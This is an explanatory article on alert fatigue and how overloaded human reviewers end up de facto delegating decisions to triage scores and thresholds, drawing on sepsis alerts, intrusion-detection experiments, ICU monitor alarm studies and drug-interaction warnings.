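# Alert fatigue and de facto delegation to triage scores

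## What alert queues are and how volume limits review

An alert queue is a list of cases that software has flagged for a person to judge. Hospitals use these queues to catch patients who may be getting worse, and security teams use them to find break-ins among the huge number of events that a computer network records. Single warnings work the same way, as when a prescriber sees a message that two drugs interact badly, or a programmer sees a request for permission before an AI coding tool runs a command. A person is formally in charge in each of these cases, but how much that person affects the outcome depends a good deal on how many alerts arrive, how many of them are true, and how long it takes to tell whether an alert is true.

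### One alert, from data to default outcome

*Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) models a workflow that the hospital system NewYork-Presbyterian was considering for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Software reads the patient's electronic health record and computes a triage score, here the predicted risk that sepsis will begin within eight hours. If the score exceeds a threshold, the software raises an alert and adds the patient to a watch list. A physician assistant works through the list on a first-come, first-served basis and can monitor only a limited number of patients per shift. The assistant has to divide the shift between new alerts and patients already under treatment. In the model, an alert counts as answered only if the assistant reaches the patient within eight hours.

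The default outcome is what happens to a case if nobody acts on its alert. For a patient the assistant never reaches, it is ordinary care, as already planned by the ward's doctors and nurses.

In this workflow, the score determines only which patients get onto the list. When the shift runs short, who gets seen depends on order of arrival, so a patient at very high risk who crosses the threshold late can wait behind one who barely crossed it early. Many other queues rank cases by score, and staff work down from the top until time runs out. Alerts below the point where they stop, called the cut line, remain in the record unopened.

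This kind of software also scores the same patient repeatedly, so one patient can set off many alerts. Hospitals often respond with silencing, which holds back further alerts on a case for a set time after the first. In intensive-care data, *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026) found that a four-hour silencing period cut repeat alerts substantially. But a patient who gets worse during those four hours triggers no new alert.

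The effect of ignoring an alert varies a lot between settings. If a prescriber clicks past a drug warning (an override), the order goes through. If nobody opens a security alert, the suspicious activity continues. But a coding tool that needs permission stops until someone answers, which gives the programmer a reason to approve quickly.

### Why most alerts about rare conditions are false

Three quantities fix how many alerts a system raises and how many of them are true. The base rate *b* is the share of all cases that really have the condition. Sensitivity, *Se*, is the share of true cases that the software flags, and specificity, *Sp*, is the share of harmless cases that it leaves alone. Out of *N* cases the software therefore raises *N·b·Se* true alerts and *N·(1−b)·(1−Sp)* false ones. The share of alerts that are true, the positive predictive value or PPV, follows directly:

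$$\text{PPV} = \frac{b \cdot Se}{b \cdot Se + (1-b)(1-Sp)}$$

This is Bayes' theorem, and when *b* is small, the false alerts in the denominator far outnumber the true ones. Axelsson applied this to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He began with a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both the sick and the healthy. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having it.

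He then imagined a small computer installation that logs a million audit records a day. At ten records per event, that makes 100,000 events, two of which he assumed were intrusions. If the detector catches both and wrongly flags one harmless event in a thousand (a specificity of 99.9%), the security officer gets about 100 false alarms a day and two real ones, a PPV of about 2%. To reach a PPV of 66%, the detector would have to wrongly flag only one harmless event in 100,000. Sensitivity affects PPV much less, since a detector with that lower error rate still has a PPV of about 58% when it catches only 70% of intrusions.

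Axelsson expected a low PPV to teach the security officer to ignore every alarm, even when there were few enough to investigate in full. This was a guess, and the arithmetic does not depend on it. He knew of no experiments on security staff, so he relied on studies of industrial plant operators. Laboratory work on false alarms can test his guess.

In a less extreme example, a hospital has 1,000 patients, of whom 30 are ill, and uses software with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90%.

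| | Ill | Not ill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 18 | 97 | 115 |
| No alert | 12 | 873 | 885 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

The PPV is 18 out of 115, or about 16%, so staff have to evaluate a little more than six patients to find one who is ill. *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores* (2015) recommends reporting this "number needed to evaluate", along with the PPV and the expected rate of alerts, because sensitivity and specificity alone do not measure the workload.

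Better sensitivity would hardly help with the false alerts. If the software caught all 30 ill patients, the PPV would rise only to about 24%. A specificity of 99% would raise it to about 65% and cut the queue from 115 alerts to 28. But a hospital would need a better model to get that improvement, because raising the threshold would also remove some of the 18 true alerts.

The term "false alarm rate" causes a lot of confusion because it has two meanings. Axelsson used it for the share of harmless cases that trigger an alert (1 minus specificity), which is 10% in the hospital example. Other writers use it for the share of alerts that are false (1 minus PPV), which is 84% in the same example.

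### When the queue outgrows the staff

If a proper look at one alert takes ten minutes, the 115 alerts need about 19 hours of work. If the staff have eight hours between them, they can properly review only 48.

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, states the general constraint. Let *V* be the number of items that need review in a period, *L* the time that one item takes at the required depth, and *C* the reviewer time available. Review at that depth is possible only if

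$$V \times L \le C$$

When *VL* exceeds *C*, the coverage ratio *C/(VL)* falls below one. In the hospital example, it is 480/1,150, or 42%. Staff can review 48 alerts properly and leave 67 unopened, or spend about four minutes on each of the 115. If they chose the 48 at random, they would reach about seven or eight of the 18 flagged patients who are really ill. Ranking by score should do better if the score still separates ill from well patients among those above the threshold.

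Spreading review time thinly across all alerts looks fairer and leaves a tidier record, because every alert gets a reviewer's name on it. Naito cites evidence that when a promotion cut patent examiners' hours per application, they searched less, granted more patents, and granted patents that were less valid on average. An institution also sees the errors its reviewers catch but not the ones they miss, so a falling catch rate can look like a falling error rate.

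Naito calls the inequality an "uncalibrated hypothesis", and nobody has measured *L* and *C* for most real queues. His stronger result is that if load grows exponentially and capacity only linearly, hiring only delays the overload. With load growing by 30% a year and staffing otherwise flat, doubling the staff delays it by 2.6 years. This result applies to patent offices, courts and journals, where anyone can submit. Naito explicitly excludes diagnosis by a fixed medical staff, where the institution controls the caseload and extra staff may keep pace, so a hospital with too many alerts may be able to fix the problem.

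One way to fix it is to design the software around the staff. *Partial VOROS* (2025), a paper on how to score classifiers, defines the limit as a cap on the total number of true and false alerts. With a cap of 48 and 18 true alerts, the hospital has room for 30 false ones, so the software would need a specificity of about 97%. *Progress in sepsis prediction models* (2026) likewise advises hospitals to consider beds and staff, as well as model performance, when they set alert thresholds. This is sensible, but it means that two patients with the same risk may get different treatment because one hospital has more nurses. The threshold will look like a medical judgment even though it partly reflects staffing.

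Reviewers also adjust on their own. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, modeled a team that checks drafts produced by AI while other work waits in line. A reviewer glances at a draft and forms an estimate π of the probability that it contains an error. An error that slips through costs *K*. Each hour of checking costs θ, mostly because it delays everything else in the queue. Checking wears down the remaining risk at a rate κ, so *r* hours of it leave a risk of π·e^(−κr). The reviewer wants to minimize θr + Kπe^(−κr). The first minute of checking pays for itself only if κKπ is greater than θ, which means that there is a cutoff:

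$$\pi^* = \frac{\theta}{\kappa K}$$

When a draft's probability of error is below the cutoff π\*, it isn't worth checking. The cutoff depends on the value of reviewer time, θ, which rises as the queue gets longer. Queue length in turn depends on how much checking people do, so the model has to solve for both together. In one example, Bartolucci and Vivo kept the arrival rate fixed and made risky drafts more common. The value of reviewer time roughly tripled, and the cutoff rose from about 0.11 to about 0.33. By their formula, the time worth spending on a draft with an even chance of error fell from about 46 minutes to about 13, even though more drafts were risky.

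The model is theoretical, its numbers are illustrative, and it concerns drafts rather than alerts. If the logic carries over, an alert with a 16% chance of being true would be worth reviewing in the calmer of those two settings but would go unreviewed in the busier one. The reviewers in the model are neither tired nor biased, and they behave reasonably given the queue. Bartolucci and Vivo also warn that an adversary can learn where a fixed cutoff lies and stay just under it, which matters for security teams.

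### Four places the decision can go

When people can't weigh every alert, something else settles the cases they don't weigh. There are four main possibilities.

1. Someone ignores the warning and their earlier choice stands. A doctor orders a drug, a message warns of an interaction, the doctor clicks past it, and the patient gets the drug.
2. The threshold or the cut line settles who gets attention. The patient just under the threshold, or the security alert in 49th place when there was time for 48, gets the default outcome.
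3. A person approves a recommendation by reflex, or acts on it because a protocol says to. The record shows a human decision, but the recommendation would have gone through whatever it was.
4. Software disposes of the case openly, under a rule that someone wrote and answers for, and nobody claims that a person looked at it.

Of the four cases, the ignored warning is one where the decision has not been handed to a machine. A simple test is to imagine changing the software's output and asking whether the outcome would change too. If a doctor clicks past every interaction warning, the software could flag a completely different set of orders and the patients would still get the same drugs. The doctor is deciding, exactly as before the hospital bought the software. Ignoring the warnings removes a check on the doctor, which may be a serious loss, but it doesn't give the score any influence over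 the decision.

The same test gives a different result at a cut line. If a patient just above the line had a slightly lower score, the reviewer would no longer see that patient, and no person would have made that choice. When reviewers approve recommendations by reflex, the dependence is even stronger, because changing the recommendation changes the outcome. Both cases are de facto delegation, in which the score or the default determines the outcome although a person is formally in charge.

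Reflexive approval by a human reviewer has several names. Wagner, in *Liable, but Not in Control?* (2019), called it "quasi-automation", where a human serves as a rubber stamp in an otherwise automated system. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which the reviewer cannot, in practice, judge independently. A plainer term is "nominal review", meaning review that exists on paper but does not separate right outputs from wrong ones.

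Closing low-scoring alerts under a written rule delegates as much to the triage score as leaving them unread when the shift ends, but it is easier to defend. An auditor can check the rule, and someone owns it, unlike a cutoff that depends on how far reviewers happened to get. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) recommend a maximum review load per reviewer, with automated policy handling low-risk, reversible actions and people handling those that are irreversible, novel or high in impact.

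A doctor who dismisses every alert may still be reassured when no alert appears. *MDEF-AI* (2026), a framework for evaluating clinical AI, calls this "AI Omission Trust", the habit of treating a low score or the absence of an alert as reassurance. The software then does affect outcomes, but only for the patients it doesn't flag, who include 12 ill people in the hospital example.

### Alert fatigue and automation bias

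People usually attribute ignored alerts to "alert fatigue", but the term is loosely defined. Ray, Wilson and colleagues, in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (2026), searched 22 systematic reviews of alerts aimed at physicians for a definition that a researcher could apply. Only one review had such a definition, and it used the number of alerts as a stand-in for fatigue. Ten of the 22 reported how often people overrode alerts, but only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate.

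A high override rate doesn't show fatigue. When 84% of alerts are false, a careful clinician who examines each one will dismiss most of them. Ray and colleagues discuss an earlier study in which doctors inappropriately overrode drug-interaction alerts more often than any other type with available data, although other types had higher override rates overall. Tired people who dismiss everything would override all types at about the same rate. These doctors seem to have been choosing which alerts to override and underestimating the danger of drug interactions. If so, the remedy would be to show more clearly how severe an interaction is. Reducing the number of these alerts, the standard remedy for fatigue, might do little and could hide real dangers.

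Ray and colleagues propose measuring alert fatigue as a significant and sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline, after controlling for other causes. This is the best available definition, though they describe it as hypothetical and nobody has validated it. Using it requires someone to judge which responses were appropriate, and measurements from before responses declined. A ward that ignored its alerts from the first day would not meet this definition, because its rate of appropriate responses would never have fallen.

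Automation bias, the opposite problem, is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information. *Deciding with the machine* (Limongi, 2026) describes two hospital scenes that show how software can have too little or too much influence on care. In the first, a nurse with alert fatigue reflexively dismisses her third sepsis alert of the night, for a patient who seems stable. In the second, automation bias leads a novice to delay reporting a patient's subtle decline because the system has flagged nothing.

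Automation bias has the clearer measure. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, describes counting the cases in which a person abandons a correct first judgment after receiving wrong advice. The effect can be very large. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) recounts an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. For very experienced readers, it fell less, from 82.3% to 45.5%. The AI was simulated and wrong unusually often, so the figures don't transfer directly to a working hospital.

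Evidence is mixed on whether long queues worsen automation bias. *MDEF-AI* describes the bias as strongest under time pressure, while *Stuck on Suggestions* finds the research inconsistent and suggests that the effect may depend on the task. The queueing model also shows that overloaded reviewers can approve items without checking them properly even if they have no automation bias. A log of overrides and approvals looks much the same whether the cause is bias or overload, so a hospital that wants to know whether it needs fewer alerts, more staff or better training has to find out which alerts were true and how reviewers responded to the true ones.

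## How people respond when most alarms are false

Axelsson guessed that a security officer who gets mostly false alarms will learn to ignore all of them. Psychologists have studied this in the laboratory since the 1980s, usually with alerts that come with a sound or a light, and their results only partly support him. Many people do stop responding to alarms that are usually false, but most will check whether an alarm is true if they can do so quickly and are not too busy.

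### Matching the odds

In his book *Cry Wolf* (1984), the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz described the "false-alarm effect", in which a warning loses credibility when the danger it announces doesn't arrive. In his experiments he threatened people with an electric shock, called it off, and found that they reacted with less fear when he threatened them again. Less fear doesn't necessarily mean less action, and evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. According to the UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023), warnings about hazards with many false alarms become less effective over time at getting people to prepare. But *Reconsidering The "Conventional Wisdom"*, a survey about weather emergencies, found that people strongly wanted warnings, and its results went against the idea that false alarms make a danger seem less severe.

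In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students answered roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true, a habit called probability matching. The rest answered all of the alarms or none.

Matching, or answering the same share of alarms as are true, works badly for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. If a share *p* of alarms is true and a person answers a share *p* of them at random, the person is right on *p*² + (1−*p*)² of them. With 25% true alarms, that is 62.5%, whereas a person who ignored every alarm would be right on 75%.

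Being right most often isn't always the goal, because a missed danger can cost far more than a wasted trip. If a miss costs *M* and answering a false alarm costs *F*, answering pays off on average when *p·M* is greater than (1−*p*)·*F*, which means

$$\text{PPV} > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, a person should answer every alarm with a PPV above about 9%. In the hospital example from the previous section, where the PPV was about 16%, staff with no way to check alarms should answer all of them if a miss is more than about five times as bad as a false alarm. Whether it makes sense to ignore alarms therefore depends heavily on what happens if nobody responds.

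Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, showed that apparent matching can be an artifact of averaging. They ran four experiments with 256 students in a simulated chemical plant. A red light flagged containers of product that might be faulty. The participant could send a container for rework or do nothing, in which case it passed inspection after five seconds. The detector always caught 80% of faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40% of sound ones. Manzey and colleagues varied only the base rate of faults, which gave PPVs of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%.

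In the first experiment, nobody could check an alarm. The average response rate fell with the PPV, to about 16% of alarms when only 10% were true, which looks a lot like matching. But individuals behaved very differently. Of the 35 people who worked with a PPV of 50% or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of the alarms, another 16 answered some and ignored others, and three answered nearly all of them.

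At PPVs of 70% and 90%, 16 of 21 people answered almost every alarm. Manzey and colleagues conclude that a person isn't really needed in the loop when people can't check alarms and more than half are true. Answering almost every alarm is de facto delegation, but it may do no harm here because a person with no other information can't do better than the alarm. The detector had become irrelevant for the 16 who ignored nearly every alarm.

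### Checking before acting

The second experiment let 80 students open a display that showed for certain whether a container was faulty. A check took about eight seconds, during which they couldn't do their other job, ordering chemicals. Even when 90% of alarms were false, checking was the most common response, and nobody ignored 90% or more of the alarms. Manzey and colleagues had expected people to skip the check at that level, since ignoring such alarms is rarely a mistake.

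These participants stayed careful and made the right decision on about 98% of alarms. People whose alarms were 70% true were right on 82%, because they had started to act on alarms without checking them. Being careful reduced how much work people finished, however. Participants completed about 61 orders when half or more of the alarms were false, compared with about 75 in the first experiment.

In the third experiment, lengthening the check to about 14 seconds made surprisingly little difference. Only three of 60 people ignored more than 80% of their alarms. In the fourth experiment, the check was short again, but another 60 people had a third task to do at the same time. The group with only 10% true alarms now ignored most of them, and three of its 12 members ignored more than 90%. The group with 30% true alarms still checked most of them.

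Axelsson's guess therefore fits people who can't check alarms and, at very low PPVs, people who are too busy to check them. The participants were students who worked for well under an hour and lost the same number of points for a miss as for a false alarm. They also had a quick check that was never wrong, which a nurse who wants to know whether a patient has sepsis does not. But Manzey and colleagues varied the PPV, the effort of checking and the workload separately, which is very hard to do on a hospital ward.

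### Relying on silence

A person can also respond to the absence of an alarm. In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), Meyer called acting on an alarm "compliance" and not acting when there is no alarm "reliance". Meyer's example is a cockpit light that warns of ice in the carburetor, which can stop an engine. A pilot complies by acting when the light comes on, and relies on the light by assuming there is no ice when it is off.

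Compliance should depend on the PPV, and reliance on the negative predictive value (NPV), which is the share of unflagged cases that are harmless. The two can differ greatly, as in the hospital example, where the PPV was about 16% and the NPV was almost 99%.

In the laboratory, people's compliance with alarms varied separately from their reliance on silence. In Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, everyone in the three groups with an NPV of 86% or more took no action on green lights, even though many ignored nearly every red one. When people could check, they were quite sensitive to misses, and a fall in NPV from 98% to 93% raised the share of green lights they checked from almost none to about 40%. With the third task added, the same fall raised the share only to about 9%, so busy people relied on silence more.

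Researchers disagree about how separate compliance and reliance are. Manzey and colleagues saw no clear sign that false alarms reduced reliance, but they cite Dixon and colleagues (2007), who found that false alarms reduced both. If Dixon's result holds more generally, a system with many false alarms might at least make people check for themselves. If it doesn't, staff can stop acting on alerts and still treat patients without one as safe.

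### Why people miss rare targets

Reviewers who look at every case still miss a larger share of true cases when those cases are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) recounts the original experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, in which people searched images for a target. They missed it 7% of the time when it appeared in 50% of images and 30% of the time when it appeared in 1%. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports a larger gap among players of a baggage-screening game, who spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

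Haste may cause some of the misses. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, argued that people get used to answering quickly when targets are rare, and that many of the misses disappear if they can correct a response. Attention also matters. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search 1,420 displays each for a letter T among Ls. After a quarter of the displays, they asked whether the person had been thinking about something else. People missed more targets when they had, and once the analysis accounted for this, the rarity of the target often added little. Dewis and colleagues don't conclude that mind wandering explains the whole effect, because some of the statistical models they compared fitted almost equally well.

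The low-prevalence effect is hard to remove. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list several remedies that failed in earlier work, such as making people wait before they respond or showing them which parts of the image they hadn't looked at. They instead mixed in extra displays that contained a target and told people afterward where it was. This improved detection on the ordinary displays with hardly any extra false alarms, but mainly for targets that closely resembled the inserted ones. Airport security already inserts fictitious weapons into X-ray images, mainly to train and monitor screeners.

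For someone working through an alert queue, the relevant prevalence is the PPV, the share of alerts that are real. In the hospital example, 3% of all patients were ill but about 16% of flagged patients were, so the software made real cases more common in the reviewer's queue. Software that blocks obvious threats and leaves the rest to a person makes real threats rarer. Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, called this the "prevalence paradox", meaning that the more attacks automation removes, the more likely people are to miss those that remain. They had participants process 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at 1%, or three attacks per person.

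### An experiment with intrusion alerts

Layman and Roden (2023), in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, tested how false alarms affect people who review security alerts. They recruited 52 volunteers through computing courses, mailing lists and the security office at a university in North Carolina. Each volunteer played a junior analyst reviewing alerts for "impossible travel", where one user logs in from two places too far apart for the time between the logins, such as Seattle and Moscow within two hours. Innocent causes included mobile devices and virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be somewhere else.

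For each alert, participants saw the two cities, the numbers of successful and failed logins, the type of internet provider, the time between logins, and the likelihood that the user was on a virtual private network. They also had a playbook with typical travel times and advice on how to judge alerts. They could escalate an alert to a senior analyst, dismiss it, or say that they didn't know. One group saw 25 true and 25 false alerts. The other saw seven true and 43 false, so 86% were false. Two further alerts contained an instruction to pick a particular answer, to catch anyone who wasn't reading. Layman and Roden discarded one person who failed this check, which left 25 people in the first group and 26 in the second.

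| | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of true alerts escalated (sensitivity) | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Mean share of true alerts escalated | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Median share of escalations that were right (precision) | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Median time for the whole task | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |
| Mean share of all decisions that were right | 0.75 | 0.76 |

The second group took about 40% longer. The differences in time and precision were statistically significant, but the difference in sensitivity was not. Layman and Roden conclude that an intrusion detector with 50% false alarms would make analysts considerably more accurate.

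The lower precision on the second set of alerts doesn't show that false alarms damaged anyone's judgment. An analyst who escalates 80% of true alerts and 20% of false ones would have a precision of 80% on the first set but about 39% on the second, because the second contains so many more false alerts. The observed median on the second set was 33% and the mean was 42%, so people may have judged individual alerts about equally well in both groups. The nearly identical shares of right decisions fit this. The extra false escalations would still waste a senior analyst's time.

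The longer time could have a similar explanation if false alerts take longer to check, and Layman and Roden say this needs more analysis. They also discuss an earlier experiment that avoids the problem, in which Dutt and colleagues trained people on alerts that were 52% or 12% true and then tested both groups on alerts that were 32% true. The people trained on more true alerts caught more attacks and raised fewer false alarms. This suggests that analysts need to see enough real attacks to learn what one looks like.

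The finding on sensitivity doesn't rule out a real decline. Each person in the second group had only seven true alerts, so one miss lowered their sensitivity by 14 percentage points. Sawyer and Hancock's participants did worst at a 1% attack rate, far lower than the 14% of alerts that were true in the second group. Both results could be right if people cope fairly well until true cases become very rare. Layman and Roden's participants also worked through the whole list in less than an hour, with no other work to do. Their results show what happens when people review every alert, which many security teams can't do.

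### Tuning the detector and the person together

If people respond differently to different alarms, a detector's best threshold depends on who receives them. In 1985, Sorkin and Woods treated an automated detector and the person who monitors it as two stages of one system and found that the best threshold for the detector alone can be a poor choice for the pair. A lower threshold catches more true cases, but it also changes how carefully the person examines each alarm.

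Suppose the hospital in the example lowers the threshold, and the scores of ill and well patients follow bell curves of equal width. The table compares staff who investigate every alert with staff who can't check alerts and instead match their response rate to the share of alerts that are true.

| | Current threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients flagged | 18 | 25 |
| False alerts | 97 | 291 |
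| PPV | 16% | 8% |
| Ill patients found if staff investigate every alert | 18 | 25 |
| Ill patients found if staff match the odds | about 3 | about 2 |

The lower threshold is better for staff who investigate every alarm, but worse for staff who match their response rate to the odds that an alarm is true, even though the software now flags seven more ill patients. The numbers are only illustrative, and most clinicians can do better than choosing at random which alarms to answer. But a vendor who reports only the software's sensitivity would recommend the lower threshold in both cases.

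### How many alarms a bedside monitor produces

Bedside monitors track a patient's heart rhythm, breathing, blood pressure and oxygen, and raise an alarm when a reading crosses a limit. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every alarm in five intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco. In 31 days, the monitors of 461 patients produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 per bed per day. A nurse with two patients on a 12-hour shift would hear about one every four minutes.

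Nurse scientists then examined 12,671 alarms of six types that signal a dangerous heart rhythm and judged 88.8% of them false. One patient, whose heart produced a weak signal in most of the electrodes, accounted for 5,725 of these alarms. Without that patient, about 80% or more of the alarms would still have been false.

True alarms often needed no action either. Drew and colleagues confirmed that 502 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast heart rhythm that can be deadly, were true. One patient, whose implanted device quickly ended each episode, accounted for 334 of them. Of the other 168, only 12 lasted 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend treatment. Those 12 came from six patients whose lives were in danger, five of whom died.

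The effect of an unanswered alarm depends on its type. Many alarms don't change the patient's treatment. The most serious keep sounding until a clinician silences them, but the clinician can do this from the central station without looking at the patient. If nobody fixes a noisy heart signal, the monitor can eventually stop checking for dangerous rhythms. Drew and colleagues also describe a widely reported death in 2010, when nobody on the unit remembered hearing the low-heart-rate alarms that had sounded before a patient's heart stopped.

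Default settings cause many of the alarms. One patient had a long-standing irregular heartbeat and a heart rate of about 130 to 135, just above the hospital's alarm limit of 130. Nobody changed the limit, and the monitor produced an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days.

### How quickly nurses respond

In *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms*, Bonafide, Localio and Holmes (2017) filmed nurses at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. According to HealthDay's *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time* (2017), the study covered 38 nurses, 100 children and 11,745 alarms, of which 50 were critical. Nurses typically took about ten minutes to respond to an alarm, but only about a minute when it was critical.

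Almost all of the Philadelphia alarms were valid, meaning that the child's reading had crossed the limit. In San Francisco, most of the alarms that the nurse scientists checked were technically wrong. Better signal processing could remove many of those, but it would do little for the Philadelphia alarms, which were accurate but unimportant. Reducing them would take different limits or a delay before the alarm sounds. In the San Francisco cardiac unit, for example, 91% of the alarms for poor blood flow to the heart ended within a minute, and the condition has to last at least a minute to count.

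Nurses who respond slowly to alarms aren't necessarily neglecting their patients. The nurses in Philadelphia had less than one critical alarm per ten hours of recorded care, and they responded to those much faster than to other alarms. A nurse may also already know why an alarm is sounding. *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, a study of a neonatal unit, found that a nurse was in the room for 35% of critical alarms, and the care itself had probably set off many of those.

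According to Fierce Healthcare's *Alarm fatigue*, the Philadelphia nurses responded fastest early in a shift, when they had only one patient, when they had less than a year's experience, and when the alarm signaled a lethal rhythm. They were also faster if they had previously responded to an alarm that needed intervention. In an earlier video study, published in 2015, Bonafide's group found that nurses responded more slowly when they had had more non-actionable alarms in the preceding two hours.

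Recent studies haven't settled how exposure causes fatigue. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* (2025) reports that under 23% of intensive-care alarms call for action. *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* (2025) surveyed 70 nurses at a German university hospital and found no significant difference in alarm fatigue between those who worked more than eight days a month and those who worked fewer. One would expect a difference if fatigue simply built up with exposure. But the survey was small, relied on self-reports, and may have missed a modest effect.

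### Removing low-value alarms

The best-known success was at Boston Medical Center. Whalen and colleagues reported in 2014 that a cardiac ward there had stopped sounding many of the brief alarms that reset themselves. The ward also made important heart-rate alarms continue until a nurse came, so they could no longer end by themselves before anyone had looked, and it let nurses adjust the limits for individual patients. Audible alarms fell by 89%, from about 88,000 a week to about 10,000, and the hospital reported no harm to patients.

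Other attempts have done less well. *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient* describes a pilot in a transplant and cardiac intensive care unit that switched off ten kinds of alert, added a ten-second delay to oxygen alarms and trained the nurses. These changes weren't enough to improve alarm fatigue. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* tested written guidance for nurses. The share of alarms they handled effectively rose from 38.9% to 46.9%, so they still silenced, delayed or ignored more than half without dealing with the cause.

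Removing an alarm means accepting the default outcome for every case it would have caught. The pilot switched off several alarms, including the one for pauses in the heartbeat. In San Francisco, switching off the alarm for three-second pauses would have prevented 1,963 false alarms but also hidden 272 real pauses. That may be worthwhile if few of those real pauses needed treatment.

### Desensitization, discounting and workload

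People may ignore alarms because they no longer notice them, have decided that the alarms are probably false, or are too busy to respond. Each cause needs a different remedy.

| Explanation | What should help | What should help little |
|---|---|---|
| Desensitization: the alarm no longer gets attention | Less exposure, quiet periods, more distinctive sounds | Making each alarm easier to check |
| Sensible discounting: the alarm isn't worth answering | A higher PPV, or a quick way to check | Fewer alarms with the same PPV |
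| Workload: nobody has time to respond | More staff, fewer alarms, faster checks | A higher PPV with the same number of alarms |

Removing low-value alarms lowers exposure, lowers workload and raises the PPV at the same time, so it is a good remedy when nobody knows the cause. For the same reason, Boston's success doesn't show which explanation was right.

The best evidence is that people discount alarms sensibly. In the laboratory, people given the same detector ignored more alarms when fewer were true, and they mostly stopped ignoring them when they could check whether they were true. Nurses took about ten minutes to respond to an ordinary alarm but one minute to respond to a critical one, so they hadn't stopped noticing alarms in general. They also responded faster after an alarm that had needed intervention, as they would if they were learning which alarms to take seriously.

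There is also good evidence that workload affects how people respond to alarms. In Manzey and colleagues' fourth experiment, adding a third task brought back the habit of ignoring alarms. Nurses with a single patient responded faster. *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses* (2020) estimates that responding to alarms takes up 35% of an intensive-care nurse's working time. Workload and the tendency to discount alarms probably reinforce each other, because a busy nurse has less time to find out which alarms are true and more reason to guess.

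The evidence for desensitization is harder to interpret. Nurses respond more slowly late in a shift, but they may be tired or behind on other work. Experienced nurses may be slower because they have stopped noticing alarms or because they know which ones to ignore. Nurses who respond more slowly after a run of non-actionable alarms could also be making a sensible judgment, since a monitor that has just produced 20 useless alarms will probably produce another. The 2010 death looks most like desensitization, because nobody remembered hearing anything, but people's memories after a death aren't very reliable evidence. Laboratory sessions are also too short to show an effect that might take months to develop.

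A ward could learn more by changing one thing at a time. It could send the heart tracing to the nurse's phone along with each alarm, which makes checking faster without changing the number of alarms or the share that are true. If nurses then responded better, desensitization would be an unlikely cause. Adding a nurse to the shift without changing the alarms would test whether workload is the cause.

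## Drug-safety warnings shown to prescribers

A drug-safety warning appears while a doctor is ordering a medicine and can still choose another, whereas a bedside alarm reports a change that has already happened. The doctor has to respond to the warning immediately, so there is no ranked queue and no cutoff. Doctors usually go ahead with the order, and hospitals have spent two decades trying to work out whether that is a problem.

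### How software checks an order

When a doctor enters an order, the prescribing software compares it with the patient's record. These checks look for problems such as allergies, wrong doses and significant drug interactions, according to PSNet, the patient-safety site of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. To find interactions, the software looks up the new drug with each of the patient's current drugs in a table of risky pairs. For allergies, it compares the drug, and often its chemical relatives, with the allergies on record. For doses, it calculates the amount ordered, using the patient's weight if necessary, and compares it with a limit. Other rules cover kidney function, age, pregnancy and duplicates of drugs the patient already takes.

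When an order matches a rule, a box typically opens over the order, shows the drug and the danger, and lets the doctor change the order or continue. Many systems also prompt for a reason. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020), a systematic review of 23 studies, found that the most common reasons were "will monitor" and "patients have tolerated before".

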